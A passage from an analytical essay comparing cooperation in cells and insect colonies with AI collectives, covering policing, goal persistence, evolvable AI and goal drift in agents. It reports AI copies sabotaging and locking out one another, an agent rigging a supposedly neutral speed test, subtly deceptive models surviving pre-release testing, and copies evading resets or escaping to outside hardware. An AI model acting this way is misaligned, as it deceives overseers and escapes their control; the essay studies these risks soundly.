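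This result relies on Frank's assumption that policing takes a fraction of whatever a member has, so a member gives up little by policing in a group that competition has already impoverished. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010) dropped this assumption in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* and found that selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. Putting a fixed cost c into Frank's formula shows why. Policing then spreads only if r(1 − r) > c, where r is relatedness, so at a cost of 0.1, r must be between about 0.11 and 0.89. Below that range, one member's policing makes too little difference to the group to offset its cost to that member.

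El Mouden and colleagues also found that policing is harder to evolve in large groups, and that it persists more easily than it starts. Getting policing started is less of a problem for AI, because a developer can build it into a collective from the beginning.

### Members who would cheat if policing stopped

Policing can leave members more inclined to compete than before. In Frank's 1996 model, if competing takes no effort, members respond to strict policing by raising their level of competition towards (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)]. With r = 0.25 and c = 0.1, it rises from 0.75 to about 3.3. Any level above 1 would destroy the group's entire output without policing, so the group would collapse if policing suddenly failed. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, which withstands great pressure at depth but explodes at the surface.

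If competing does take effort, members usually compete less once policing is strict, because the effort is mostly wasted. Honeybees and wasps seem to fit this case better, since few of their workers lay eggs where policing is effective. But the model suggests that shared goals have an advantage over enforcement, because members who share goals do not become dangerous when enforcement lapses.

Members don't need to share the work of policing equally. In one of Frank's examples, policing has a cost of 0.1, half the members have 7.5% more resources than average, and half have 7.5% less. The half with more resources police twice as much as the average member, and the half with less do not police at all. This fits the idea that an AI collective could rely on a small group of enforcers.

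Some enforcement pays off only later. In another model in the 2003 paper, members can expel selfish neighbours after a first period and enjoy a more cooperative group in a second. Expulsion begins to spread if:

c < K(d − r) / (1 − d)

c is how much an individual loses by expelling others, d is how much it loses by cooperating, and K is how much the second period matters relative to the first. If d = 0.4 and r = 0.1, c can be as high as 0.5 when both periods matter equally, but only 0.05 when the second matters a tenth as much. A collective that punishes cheaters by cutting off their computing power would therefore struggle to motivate enforcers who expect to leave or be deleted soon.

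### What policing costs honeybees

Honeybee policing works differently from policing on the shared pasture. Frank points out that when workers eat each other's eggs, they shift reproduction to the queen, which does not in itself make the colony more productive. The colony produces more only if workers respond by laying less and working more. In 2003 there was no direct evidence that they did. Wenseleers and Ratnieks later compared ten species and found fewer laying workers where policing was better, but they did not measure how much work colonies gained.

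The harm from mistakes is easier to measure. The heavy loss of queen-laid eggs in Ratnieks and Visscher's experiment suggested that this harm was large, but the researchers had moved those eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (2014) measured how often workers remove eggs left where the queen laid them. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers wrongly removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs in cells used for males and 4.1% of those in cells used for workers. Within three days, the queen had refilled 85% of the emptied male cells and 61% of the emptied worker cells.

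The lasting loss was therefore only about 1.5% of eggs in either kind of cell. This figure leaves out the third day and the time workers spend inspecting cells, but it suggests that enforcers can tolerate some false alarms if losses are easy to replace. The mice with overactive p53 could not replace their losses as easily.

### Why diverse honeybee colonies outgrow uniform ones

A group could avoid much of the need for policing by keeping its members alike, but honeybees have evolved towards less similar workers. When a queen mates with 15 males instead of one, the relatedness among her workers falls from 0.75 to 0.28, yet her colony does better.

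In *Genetic Diversity May Be the Key to New Honey Bee Colony Success* (2007), Mattila and Seeley compared newly founded colonies of both kinds. They inseminated 12 queens with sperm from 15 males each and nine queens with sperm from one male each, using different males for every queen (Cornell University, *Genetic diversity in honeybee colonies boosts productivity*, 2007). In early June they induced the colonies to swarm, which is when the queen leaves with several thousand workers to build a new nest. Both kinds of colony started with similar numbers of workers.

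| Measure | Diverse colonies compared with uniform ones |
|---|---|
| Comb built in the first two weeks | 30% more |
| Food stored in the first two weeks | 39% more |
| Foraging in the first two weeks | 27–78% more |
| Bees at the end of summer | 5 times as many |
| Males reared by the end of summer | 8 times as many |
| Survival for a year | About 25%, compared with none |

All the uniform colonies had starved by December. Survival alone is weak evidence, because only three of the 12 diverse colonies survived. If diversity made no difference, three survivors out of 21 colonies would all come from the diverse group about 17% of the time. The differences in growth are more convincing, and they appeared early enough to explain the later starvation.

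The difference may arise partly because diverse workers respond to problems at different times. *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) reports that colonies with several fathers keep their brood at a steadier temperature. Workers with different fathers start fanning the nest at different temperatures, so a slight rise brings out a few fanners rather than enough to cool the nest too much. Workers in diverse colonies also performed more waggle dances, which direct nestmates to food, and their colonies gained more weight when nectar was briefly abundant.

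Diversity also helps against disease, since a parasite that thrives on one family of workers may do badly on another. Tarpy and Seeley set up colonies whose queens had sperm from either one or ten males, and left the colonies exposed to natural infections from early spring until late summer. Of the 20 colonies, 80% caught at least one brood disease and 75% at least one parasite of adult bees. The colonies with ten fathers had less severe brood disease.

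*Characterization of the Active Microbiotas Associated with Honey Bees*, a 2012 study, gives weaker support. It found fewer traces of potentially harmful groups of bacteria in diverse colonies, but researchers do not know whether all of these groups harm bees.

These experiments do not show that uniform colonies are generally worse. Honeybee queens have long mated with many males, so a colony with one father lacks diversity that the species has come to depend on. Most ant queens mate with only one or two males, and ants are very successful.

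### How much of the benefit comes from less cheating

Diverse colonies may also do better because their workers are less selfish. Mattila, Reeve and Smith (2012), in *Promiscuous Honey Bee Queens Increase Colony Productivity by Suppressing Worker Selfishness*, found that workers' ovaries were more developed in colonies whose queen had received sperm from only one male than in diverse colonies. In colonies where workers had more developed ovaries, they did fewer tasks, and the colony foraged and danced less.

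They suggest two explanations. Workers who share one father are more closely related to each other's sons, so they gain more when workers reproduce. Or a queen with little variety in her sperm may seem likely to fail soon, which would make it worthwhile for workers to prepare to lay eggs. In either case, some of the advantage in Mattila and Seeley's experiment could come from reduced conflict rather than a wider range of abilities.

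An experiment with many more males helps to separate these effects. Delaplane, Pietravalle and colleagues (2015), in *Honey Bee Colonies Headed by Hyperpolyandrous Queens Have Improved Brood Rearing Efficiency*, inseminated queens with sperm from 15, 30 or 60 males. Colonies with 30 or 60 fathers reared more brood per bee than colonies with 15, and fewer of their samples contained *Varroa* mites, a dangerous parasite. But increasing the number of fathers from 15 to 60 only lowers relatedness among workers from 0.28 to 0.26, which hardly changes their reasons to lay or police eggs. The extra benefit therefore probably came from genetic diversity itself, perhaps because colonies with more fathers were more likely to include some workers with rare and useful traits.

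Genetic diversity can be harmful when policing stops, as it normally does in honey bee colonies left without a queen. *Genotypic diversity in queenless honey bee colonies reduces fitness* (Bratkowski, Pirk and colleagues, 2012) compared such colonies. Those whose workers had 20 fathers produced fewer adult males than those whose workers had one or ten fathers, or whose lost queen had mated naturally. The males from the 20-father colonies also began to fly later. The researchers suspect that families of workers were competing to reproduce.

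This fits the idea that diverse colonies need policing, but the evidence is limited. Colonies with ten fathers did not suffer the same loss, and losing a queen changes many things besides policing.

### Uniformity and suppression as substitutes

In Frank's model, a group can produce 90% of its potential output if its members have a relatedness of 0.9 and no policing, or if they are much less related and devote 10% of their potential output to complete policing. Relatedness and suppression can therefore partly substitute for each other. Honeybee colonies, which have tens of thousands of workers, combine genetic diversity with strict policing. In Argentine ant supercolonies, the workers are almost unrelated but sterile.

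Uniformity and suppression can also work together, as they do in large animals, which start from a single cell but still need defences against cancer.

The honeybee evidence supports Hanson's view that variety is valuable and Shulman's view that large groups need to suppress cheating. It gives less support to Shulman's proposal to fill a group with copies of one carefully tested mind. Such copies might share a vulnerability, as bees that share a father do, and repeat one another's mistakes.

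But greater variety among bees always brings conflicts of interest, because workers with different fathers differ both in how they work and in whose sons they would prefer to rear. An AI collective could avoid this trade-off if its members' skills could vary while their goal stayed the same. Dai thinks that combination is likely, while Hanson doubts it.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

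The numbers in this calculation are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose a goal-preserving collective spends a share c of its output on suppression, while a drift-tolerant rival spends nothing. Suppression lets the first collective grow larger, and its larger scale multiplies the output of each machine by s. After paying for suppression, it keeps s(1 − c) per machine, compared with 1 for its rival. It therefore comes out ahead only if:

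s > 1 / (1 − c)

If suppression takes 10% of output, the added scale has to raise output per machine by more than 11% (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). If it takes 30%, the required gain is 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43).

The size a collective needs to break even rises much faster than the share of its resources it uses for suppression. If each doubling in size raises output per machine by 5%, a collective that uses 10% of its resources for suppression would break even at about 4.5 times its rival's size, while one that uses 30% would have to be about 160 times as large.

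Contracts also need enforcement, so if the rival spends 5% of its output on courts, deposits and arbitration, the required gains fall to about 6% and 36%. But the calculation assumes that suppression takes the same share of output at every group size. If larger groups need more reliable enforcement, as some insect colonies may, that share could rise until further growth brings no net benefit.

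## Whether agreement among members also keeps the group's goal fixed

The gain from scale in that calculation requires only that members want the same thing at the same time. A goal-preserving collective also uses resources to keep its goal the same over the years, and biology offers much less support for the idea that this is worthwhile. Bodies and insect colonies suppress cheaters very well, but their own traits keep evolving.

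### Aligned bodies still evolve

Birds descend from much larger dinosaurs. Every animal in that line grew from a single cell, which kept its cells aligned but did not stop the lineage's size and shape from changing. Similarly, honeybee queens evolved from mating with one male to mating with ten or more, and their colonies still work as units.

Suppressing cheaters may even make a group evolve more readily, because selection then acts mainly on differences between groups. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes how selection can shape adaptations of the whole group once the group itself varies, reproduces and passes on its traits.

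Selection has always favoured bodies that leave descendants. That aim has stayed fixed because lineages that left too few descendants died out, not because any mechanism inside the body protects it. AI collectives under the same pressure would tend to keep the goal of growing and copying themselves, whatever goals their developers had given them.

### Four combinations of agreement and persistence

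A collective can have agreement, persistence, both or neither:

| | The goal persists | The goal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree | Every copy restarts each night from the same saved state | One update gives every copy the same new goal |
| Members disagree | The collective's overall goal stays fixed, but a few members secretly work for something else | Copies learn from different work and drift apart |

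Dog breeds are a biological example of how a group's members can agree while the group changes over time. The members of a breed are much alike, but breeders have changed the breeds greatly over the generations.

Suppose that 10,000 copies of a model run a delivery company, and all have the goal of delivering parcels as fast as possible. Then an update changes every copy's goal to saving fuel. The copies that plan routes can still rely on reports from the copies that drive the vans, and nobody has to watch for copies with goals of their own. The company still gets all the savings that Dai attributes to shared values, even though its original goal is gone.

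Such a company falls between the two kinds of collective in the debate, because it uses resources to keep its members in agreement but not to keep its goal fixed. It might also outcompete both. If agreement takes 6% of output and keeping the goal fixed takes another 4%, a collective that does both keeps 90% of its output, while one whose members change their goal together keeps 94%. At equal size, the collective that can change its goal has about 4% more output to use, which could decide the outcome in Shulman's subsistence market. It can also switch to more profitable goals. A fixed goal therefore has to bring some advantage beyond day-to-day coordination, and its defenders can point to three.

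### Changes in unison need a source that everyone trusts

Members that change their goal together must get the new goal from some source, and whoever controls that source controls them all. Cape honeybee workers exploit this kind of trust when they take over other colonies by giving off queen-like scents. If the delivery company's copies accept any update signed with a secret key, anyone who steals the key can redirect all 10,000 at once. The company could require approval from five of seven separate offices, but if copies of one model staff them all, the same trick might fool every office.

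A goal that never changes is easier to check. Each copy can calculate a fingerprint of its saved file, a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does, and compare it with the number recorded at the start. No equally simple test can distinguish a legitimate new goal from a hijacked one. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the file has not changed, and the developers may have put the wrong goal in it.

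A trusted source can also be wrong even if no one has captured it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, modelled a population whose members generate variants of themselves, score them with an evaluator and keep the best. Each member chooses between two actions, and in each generation the environment randomly determines which action succeeds for everyone. If the first action succeeds 70% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 70% of its members choose it. A lineage whose members all chose the same action would die out the first time that action failed.

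Now suppose the evaluator wrongly rewards an even split. Lo and Zhao measure the lost growth as:

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

Here p is how often the first action succeeds and f is the share of members that choose it. With p = 0.7 and f = 0.5, the loss is 0.08, so the lineage grows about 8% less per generation than it could. Generating more variants only brings the population to the wrong split sooner, while its measured score keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow. If a collective gives all its members the same evaluator, it would also have no dissenters whose better results might expose the mistake.

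### What resets can and cannot preserve

Shulman's method of returning copies to a saved state can keep the copies in agreement and their goal fixed. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of drifting from the original goal in each period, independently of the others. Without resets, about 37% of the copies still match the original after 100 periods (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the collective resets every copy every ten periods, the share falls to just over 90% before each reset (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904) and then returns to 100%.

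If members' goals drift independently, the group loses both its agreement and its original goal, but if they all drift in the same way, it loses only the original goal. If a collective updates all its copies at once, and each update has a 1% chance of changing the goal, the original goal has a 37% chance of surviving 100 updates. The copies agree with one another whether or not it survives.

Resets do not prevent this second kind of drift if the collective keeps updating the saved state with what its workers learn, as Hanson thought it would need to. Each update could change the goal that every later copy starts with. A collective that never edits the saved state avoids that risk, but it can build on what its workers learn only by storing facts and tools outside their minds.

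Keeping a model's file intact is comparatively easy. Suppose a model takes up 8 trillion bits and each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day. About 120 bits would then flip every day. If the collective stores three copies and restores each bit daily to the value that at least two of them share, an error gets through only when the same bit flips in two copies on the same day. At these rates, that would happen about once in 500,000 years. No animal copies its genes so faithfully, which is one reason AI goals might persist better than any biological trait. The danger comes mainly from deliberate changes, such as retraining.

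Resets also reach only the copies that the collective still controls. Suppose that 5% of the copies that have drifted by the time of a reset avoid it and all later resets. After 100 resets, about 38% of the copies would be out of reach, even if none of them multiplied. If they did multiply, they could take over much sooner.

A few cancers have escaped in a similar way. A cancer normally dies with its body, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes tumour lineages in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that pass from one animal to another. These lineages have outlived the animals in which they arose and are still evolving. An AI copy that moved to hardware outside its collective could likewise escape the resets that keep other copies aligned.

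### Parts that cannot synchronise

Sending everyone the same update works only if the update arrives in time. Millidge's distant colonies would have to make most decisions alone, so they can stay in agreement only if each one keeps the goal by itself. If two isolated colonies each have a 37% chance of keeping the original goal, the chance that both do is about 13% (0.366² ≈ 0.134). They might still agree if both changed in the same way, but that is unlikely when they could drift towards many different goals.

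When a species splits into separate populations, they often evolve in different directions, even though the cells within each animal continue to cooperate. Biology therefore does not support the idea that agreement among members keeps a group's goal fixed.

This is the best argument that agreement requires persistence, but it applies to few collectives on Earth, because copies in data centres on different continents can exchange messages in under a second. Only copies that have to work for long periods without a connection would face a similar problem.

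### Whether natural selection will act on AI

If a collective's goal can change, it might vary at random or shift steadily towards whatever helps the collective spread. The second outcome requires natural selection, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems will be subject to it.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among companies and armed forces may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, with bad results because natural selection tends to favour selfishness. For example, an AI system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so companies that use the less constrained system may do better. Hendrycks also expected new generations of AI to follow one another within minutes. The systems least constrained by their programmers would improve fastest and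 drift furthest from their original design, so a collective that spent resources on keeping its goal would be at a disadvantage.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that selection does not have to be blind. People with foresight who choose which systems to copy can favour obedience, as breeders of domestic animals often did. Boudry and Friederich therefore doubt that even a ruthless market would produce selfish AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision.

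Szathmáry, who helped to found the theory of major transitions, took up the question in April 2026 with the virus researcher Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Their paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library, concerns "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve by natural selection. It contrasts two scenarios:

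- **Breeder.** People decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce.
- **Ecosystem.** Selection arises in an open environment without human control, so the systems that are best at copying themselves spread.

Müller and colleagues warn that ecosystem conditions reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. In Tierra, small self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them.

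They also think breeding could fail. Farmers mostly selected animals for traits, such as milk or meat, that did not affect the farmers' control over them, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may help the systems escape control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for ways to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the reset example, copies that could avoid resets would pass that ability on to their own copies. The three researchers want reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control.

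### Boudry's reply that AI is domesticated

Boudry answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that today's AI remains domesticated. A shorter version appeared in July 2026 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the journal that had published the original paper. One disputed example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that whether an agent produces offspring depends largely on how well it scores on two sets of programming tasks that people chose.

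Boudry thinks selection can count as breeding without being centralised. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred plants and animals without a common plan, and their varied preferences pulled the breeds in different directions. Intelligence need not bring a desire for power, since chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. When models appear to deceive people, developers retrain them, which selects against the behaviour.

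Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They accept that these abilities did not come from evolution, but argue that they could make an ecosystem possible.

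In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have always judged by outward traits, and bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Boudry also denies that models deceive in the biological sense. Deception helps an animal survive or reproduce, but how well a deployed model misleads a user has no effect on its future copies.

But a model can gain copies by misleading its testers before release. Suppose developers test 1,000 variants, of which 900 are honest, 90 deceive clumsily and 10 deceive subtly. The tests catch 95% of the clumsy deceivers but only 10% of the subtle ones, so four or five clumsy deceivers and nine subtle ones remain. Deceptive variants have fallen from 10% to 1.5% of the total, as Boudry would expect. But two-thirds of the remaining deceivers are subtle ones, which the tests rarely catch, and this is what worries Müller and colleagues. The calculation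 holds whether or not the models have interests of their own, as long as later versions inherit the behaviour.

Boudry better describes how people currently select AI systems, but domestication does not keep a goal fixed. Developers change models to suit their customers, much as breeders change animals to suit themselves. The breeder and ecosystem scenarios differ in who or what directs the change. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the dispute is mainly about how close the danger is.

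### How resets could prevent selection

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a practical way to judge that distance. They would check an AI system and its surroundings for five properties:

1. It can start new copies of itself on its own.
2. Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to later versions.
3. It can produce variants, for example by rewriting or retraining itself.
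4. Something determines which variants spread, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding removal.
5. It can act on the outside world, for example through web browsers or rented computers.

A collective that resets its workers and never edits their saved state lacks the second property. A worker may change while working, but the change disappears at the next reset, so selection cannot build on it. A drift-tolerant collective could have all five properties if its agents earned money, modified themselves and spent their earnings on running more copies. Contracts might stop those agents from stealing, but they would not stop the agents that valued reproduction most from becoming more common.

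If a collective's founders care what goals it will have in the distant future, they may accept slower growth to prevent selection from determining those goals. This reason for keeping goals fixed is separate from any benefit to coordination, and it does not show that the collective would outcompete a rival that let its goals change.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Selection could also act on people and AI together. In 2025 Paul Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg argued that humans and AI might eventually become a single evolutionary individual as they grow more dependent on each other, much as two microbes merged to form the complex cell. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes their scenario, in which humans could provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information.

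Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that the AI would not have to reproduce by itself, since it would be enough to copy the algorithms on parents' devices to their children's. Families whose combination of people and AI worked well could then leave more descendants with similar combinations.

Businesses might change in the same way, and faster. They already compete, but they do not normally produce offspring that resemble them. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes how a firm could store its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and recruit new people to work with it. Markets would favour the combinations of AI and people that copied themselves most reliably, and firms would tend to keep employees who followed the AI's routines. The members of such a firm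 might agree closely while competition gradually changed the firm's goal.

Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and current trends are weak evidence that a transition has begun. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that the growing complexity and teamwork of AI agents resemble features of past transitions, but that similar changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

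If a merger did occur, humans would not keep lasting control over its aims just because they had started it. In the merger that formed the complex cell, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which came to control the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential to the new individual but no longer in charge of it.

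## Whether copies of one AI model share goals

Keeping a collective's goal fixed helps coordination only if its members share that goal to begin with. Dai expected copies of one AGI to keep the same values even after learning different specialities. But in an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, copies of one model sabotaged one another when they had conflicting instructions. In other experiments, agents have drifted from their goals during long tasks, even though the underlying model stayed the same.

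### What copies have in common

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. Copies have identical weights, so they respond to the same text in the same way, apart from random variation. But each copy responds to its own context, which is text that includes its instructions and a record of what it has done so far.

| | Do copies share it? | What it contributes |
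|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, unless someone retrains some of the copies | Skills and general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests |
| Instructions | Only if their operators give them the same ones | The task, and whose interests to serve |
| Record of work | Not once they start doing different work | Past events, and examples of how the agent has behaved |
| Stored memory | Only if the collective gives them the same notes | Lessons from earlier tasks |

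Copies with identical weights can have conflicting goals. Suppose training has taught every copy to do what its user wants, and two copies negotiate the sale of a house, one for the buyer and one for the seller. The buyer's copy tries to lower the price and the seller's copy tries to raise it, although both follow the same rule.

### Three copies with conflicting tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind of conflict. In each episode, three instances of one model shared a computer, and each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. They did not know about one another at first. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each of several models and watched the instances for four hours in each episode.

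Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage them. Agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own activity.

The models differed in how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, one of the newest models tested, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking out the others by force or never settled. In some others, all but one agent gave up.

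Agents that reached a truce often did so after recognising that the others had different instructions rather than hostile intentions. They removed their sabotage, apologised and asked a human to decide. But more capable agents were not always more peaceful. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and a related model, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test which programming language ran fastest and let the winner keep the program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. It won, and the others gave up the tasks their users had set.

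The early sabotage supports the argument in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* that cooperating with a near-copy of oneself may not be trivial. The truces are closer to Hanson's contracts than to Shulman's shared values, because agents with different aims negotiated them. Shared training may have made the truces easier to reach. But each episode used only one model, so the experiment does not show whether copies settle disputes more easily with each other than with other models.

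The experiment also made conflict unavoidable, so it does not show how often copies conflict in ordinary use. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents running one model completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours when they had a single shared task, a lead agent and a common database.

### Why clonal cells have less reason to fight

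The cells of a body also receive different instructions. Chemical signals switch on different genes in a liver cell and a skin cell, which then do different work. But both can pass on their shared genes only through the body's eggs or sperm, so a liver cell that damaged the skin would also make its own genes less likely to be passed on.

Copies of a model have no such common interest unless someone gives them one. In Anthropic's experiment, an agent completed its task only if the program ended up in that agent's language, so it failed if another copy succeeded. Which agent won also had no effect on the number of future copies of the model.

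Hamilton's rule can be adapted to show how copies of a model differ from clonal cells. Suppose an agent helps another when *vB* > *C*, where *B* is the benefit to the other agent's task, *C* is the cost to its own, and *v* is how much it values the other's success. Here *v* replaces relatedness, which is 1 between clonal cells, but identical weights do not guarantee that *v* is 1. It is 1 if two copies share one task, but 0 if they care only about their separate tasks, in which case neither has a reason to make even a small sacrifice for the other.

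### How long one agent keeps its goal

Copies given the same instructions can still come to disagree if they drift from those instructions as they work. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this drift in a simulated investment fund. An AI agent managed the fund's shares, and its goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Colleagues, investors and the press then sent it messages that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

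The researchers compared the share of its budget that each agent invested in line with its goal with and without this pressure. If the pressure lowered the share from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. They tested four models from 2024 and ran each test 20 times with different random conditions.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, the agents' scores after 30 rounds of trading ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Telling the agents to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

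In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Its new investments never drifted from that goal in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few of its old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit.

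An agent could drift because a lot of text separates the original instruction from the decision, or because it imitates its own earlier behaviour. To test which, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, which mostly produced much less drift. When they instead kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that imitation matters more than the amount of text, but most of the correlations behind that conclusion were not statistically significant.

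### Drift inherited from another agent

If agents imitate the behaviour recorded in their context, one agent's drift could spread to another that takes over its work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the same simulated fund with newer models, mostly from 2025. All the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure when they worked from their own records.

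The researchers then had each model continue from a record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 rounds. Over the next ten rounds, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions that reason before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder test, where the inherited record included a temporary goal lasting 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten rounds. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones.

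Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated hospital emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Most models recovered fully, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing investments.

How much drift accumulates depends on how often agents correct what they inherit. Suppose a long project passes from one agent to the next, and an agent that inherits an on-goal record has a 2% chance of drifting. If an agent that inherits a drifted record has a 50% chance of returning to the goal, about 4% of agents will be off the goal in the long run (0.02/0.52). If the chance of recovery is only 10%, about 17% will be (0.02/0.12). If agents never recover, about 64% of projects will have drifted after 50 handovers (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

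An agent's own record can also keep it pursuing an old goal. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 rounds and then changed its original instructions to favour low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

The delivery company in the earlier example might therefore fail to change all its copies' goals with one update. If the update only changes their instructions, copies with long records might keep the old goal while fresh copies adopt the new one. The company could avoid this by restarting every copy, but the copies would then lose anything useful in their records that the company hadn't saved elsewhere.

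### Drift towards values learned in training

Copies can also drift in the same direction, because their training gives them the same preferences. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a series of 12 tasks and told them to favour one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code argued for the other value. The researchers ran each test ten times with each of three models.

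GPT-5 mini at first obeyed an instruction to skip a security check for speed, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. It drifted little when its instructions favoured security and the comments contained arguments for speed. The other two models mostly followed both instructions.

If GPT-5 mini's ten runs had been ten members of a collective, they would all have ended up agreeing, but they would have abandoned the goal their operator set. The collective would have had agreement among members but not persistence over time. Whether this is a failure depends on whose goal matters, since the model's developer may well prefer that it protect security.

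Training can pull different models in different directions. In a test that set privacy against the usefulness of data, comments in favour of privacy moved GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 towards privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from it when the comments argued for more useful data. A collective of different models could therefore stop agreeing under pressures that would change identical copies in the same way. But Saebo and colleagues used small programs and tested only values related to safety, so other goals may drift differently.

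### Changes that agents make to themselves

Agents can also change through what they learn while working. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested an agent that recorded strategies from past work and reused them later. Its underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, kept the same weights throughout. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it built up this memory, but only 54.4% after three rounds of ordinary software work. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

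Memory can also lead an agent to pursue something that usually accompanies its goal instead of the goal itself. In one of the study's examples, a customer service agent learns that refunds tend to get good ratings and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. If copies serve different customers and keep separate memories, they could develop different habits of this kind.

The study also looked at models that retrained themselves on tasks they had created, which does change the weights. Two small models became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. A fall in refusals may not mean the goal changed, since the software agent may still have been trying to write working code. *SEABench* (2026) also criticises this line of research for relying on existing safety tests, which do not capture how agents change over long periods.

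Self-improvement does not always cause large changes. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) put the small model Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of improvement on 189 tasks and measured how far its answers drifted from their starting point. Their drift index combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical patterns. It averaged 0.32 to 0.35 across three kinds of task, below their warning level of 0.44.

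That average is partly a result of the design, because the procedure stopped work on a task if the index passed its warning level. The index also measures changes in answers rather than in goals. The model broke the researchers' rules 170 times on questions that tested truthfulness, mostly by making things up or sounding too certain, but never in programming or mathematics. Rules that a computer can easily check may therefore be easier to preserve than a goal such as honesty.

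### Exact copies and steady behaviour

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could make it possible to preserve detailed goals for millions or even trillions of years, partly because error correction can keep a stored file intact for a very long time, as in the earlier example with three copies of a model. A collective could also store whole minds. If later members disagreed about what the original goal meant, they could restart one of these minds and ask it.

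But an agent's behaviour can drift from its goal even when its weights stay intact. Shao's software agent began accepting many more harmful requests within three rounds of work, and checking its weights would not have revealed the problem.

Stored copies can still help correct behaviour. A collective could regularly replace its workers with fresh copies, as Shulman proposed for emulations, or ask a fresh copy to review a worker's decisions. But the results on inherited drift suggest that a reviewer who reads the worker's full record might adopt the worker's drift. Giving the reviewer only the original goal and a short list of checked facts may be safer, although the list could leave out the evidence that something has gone wrong.

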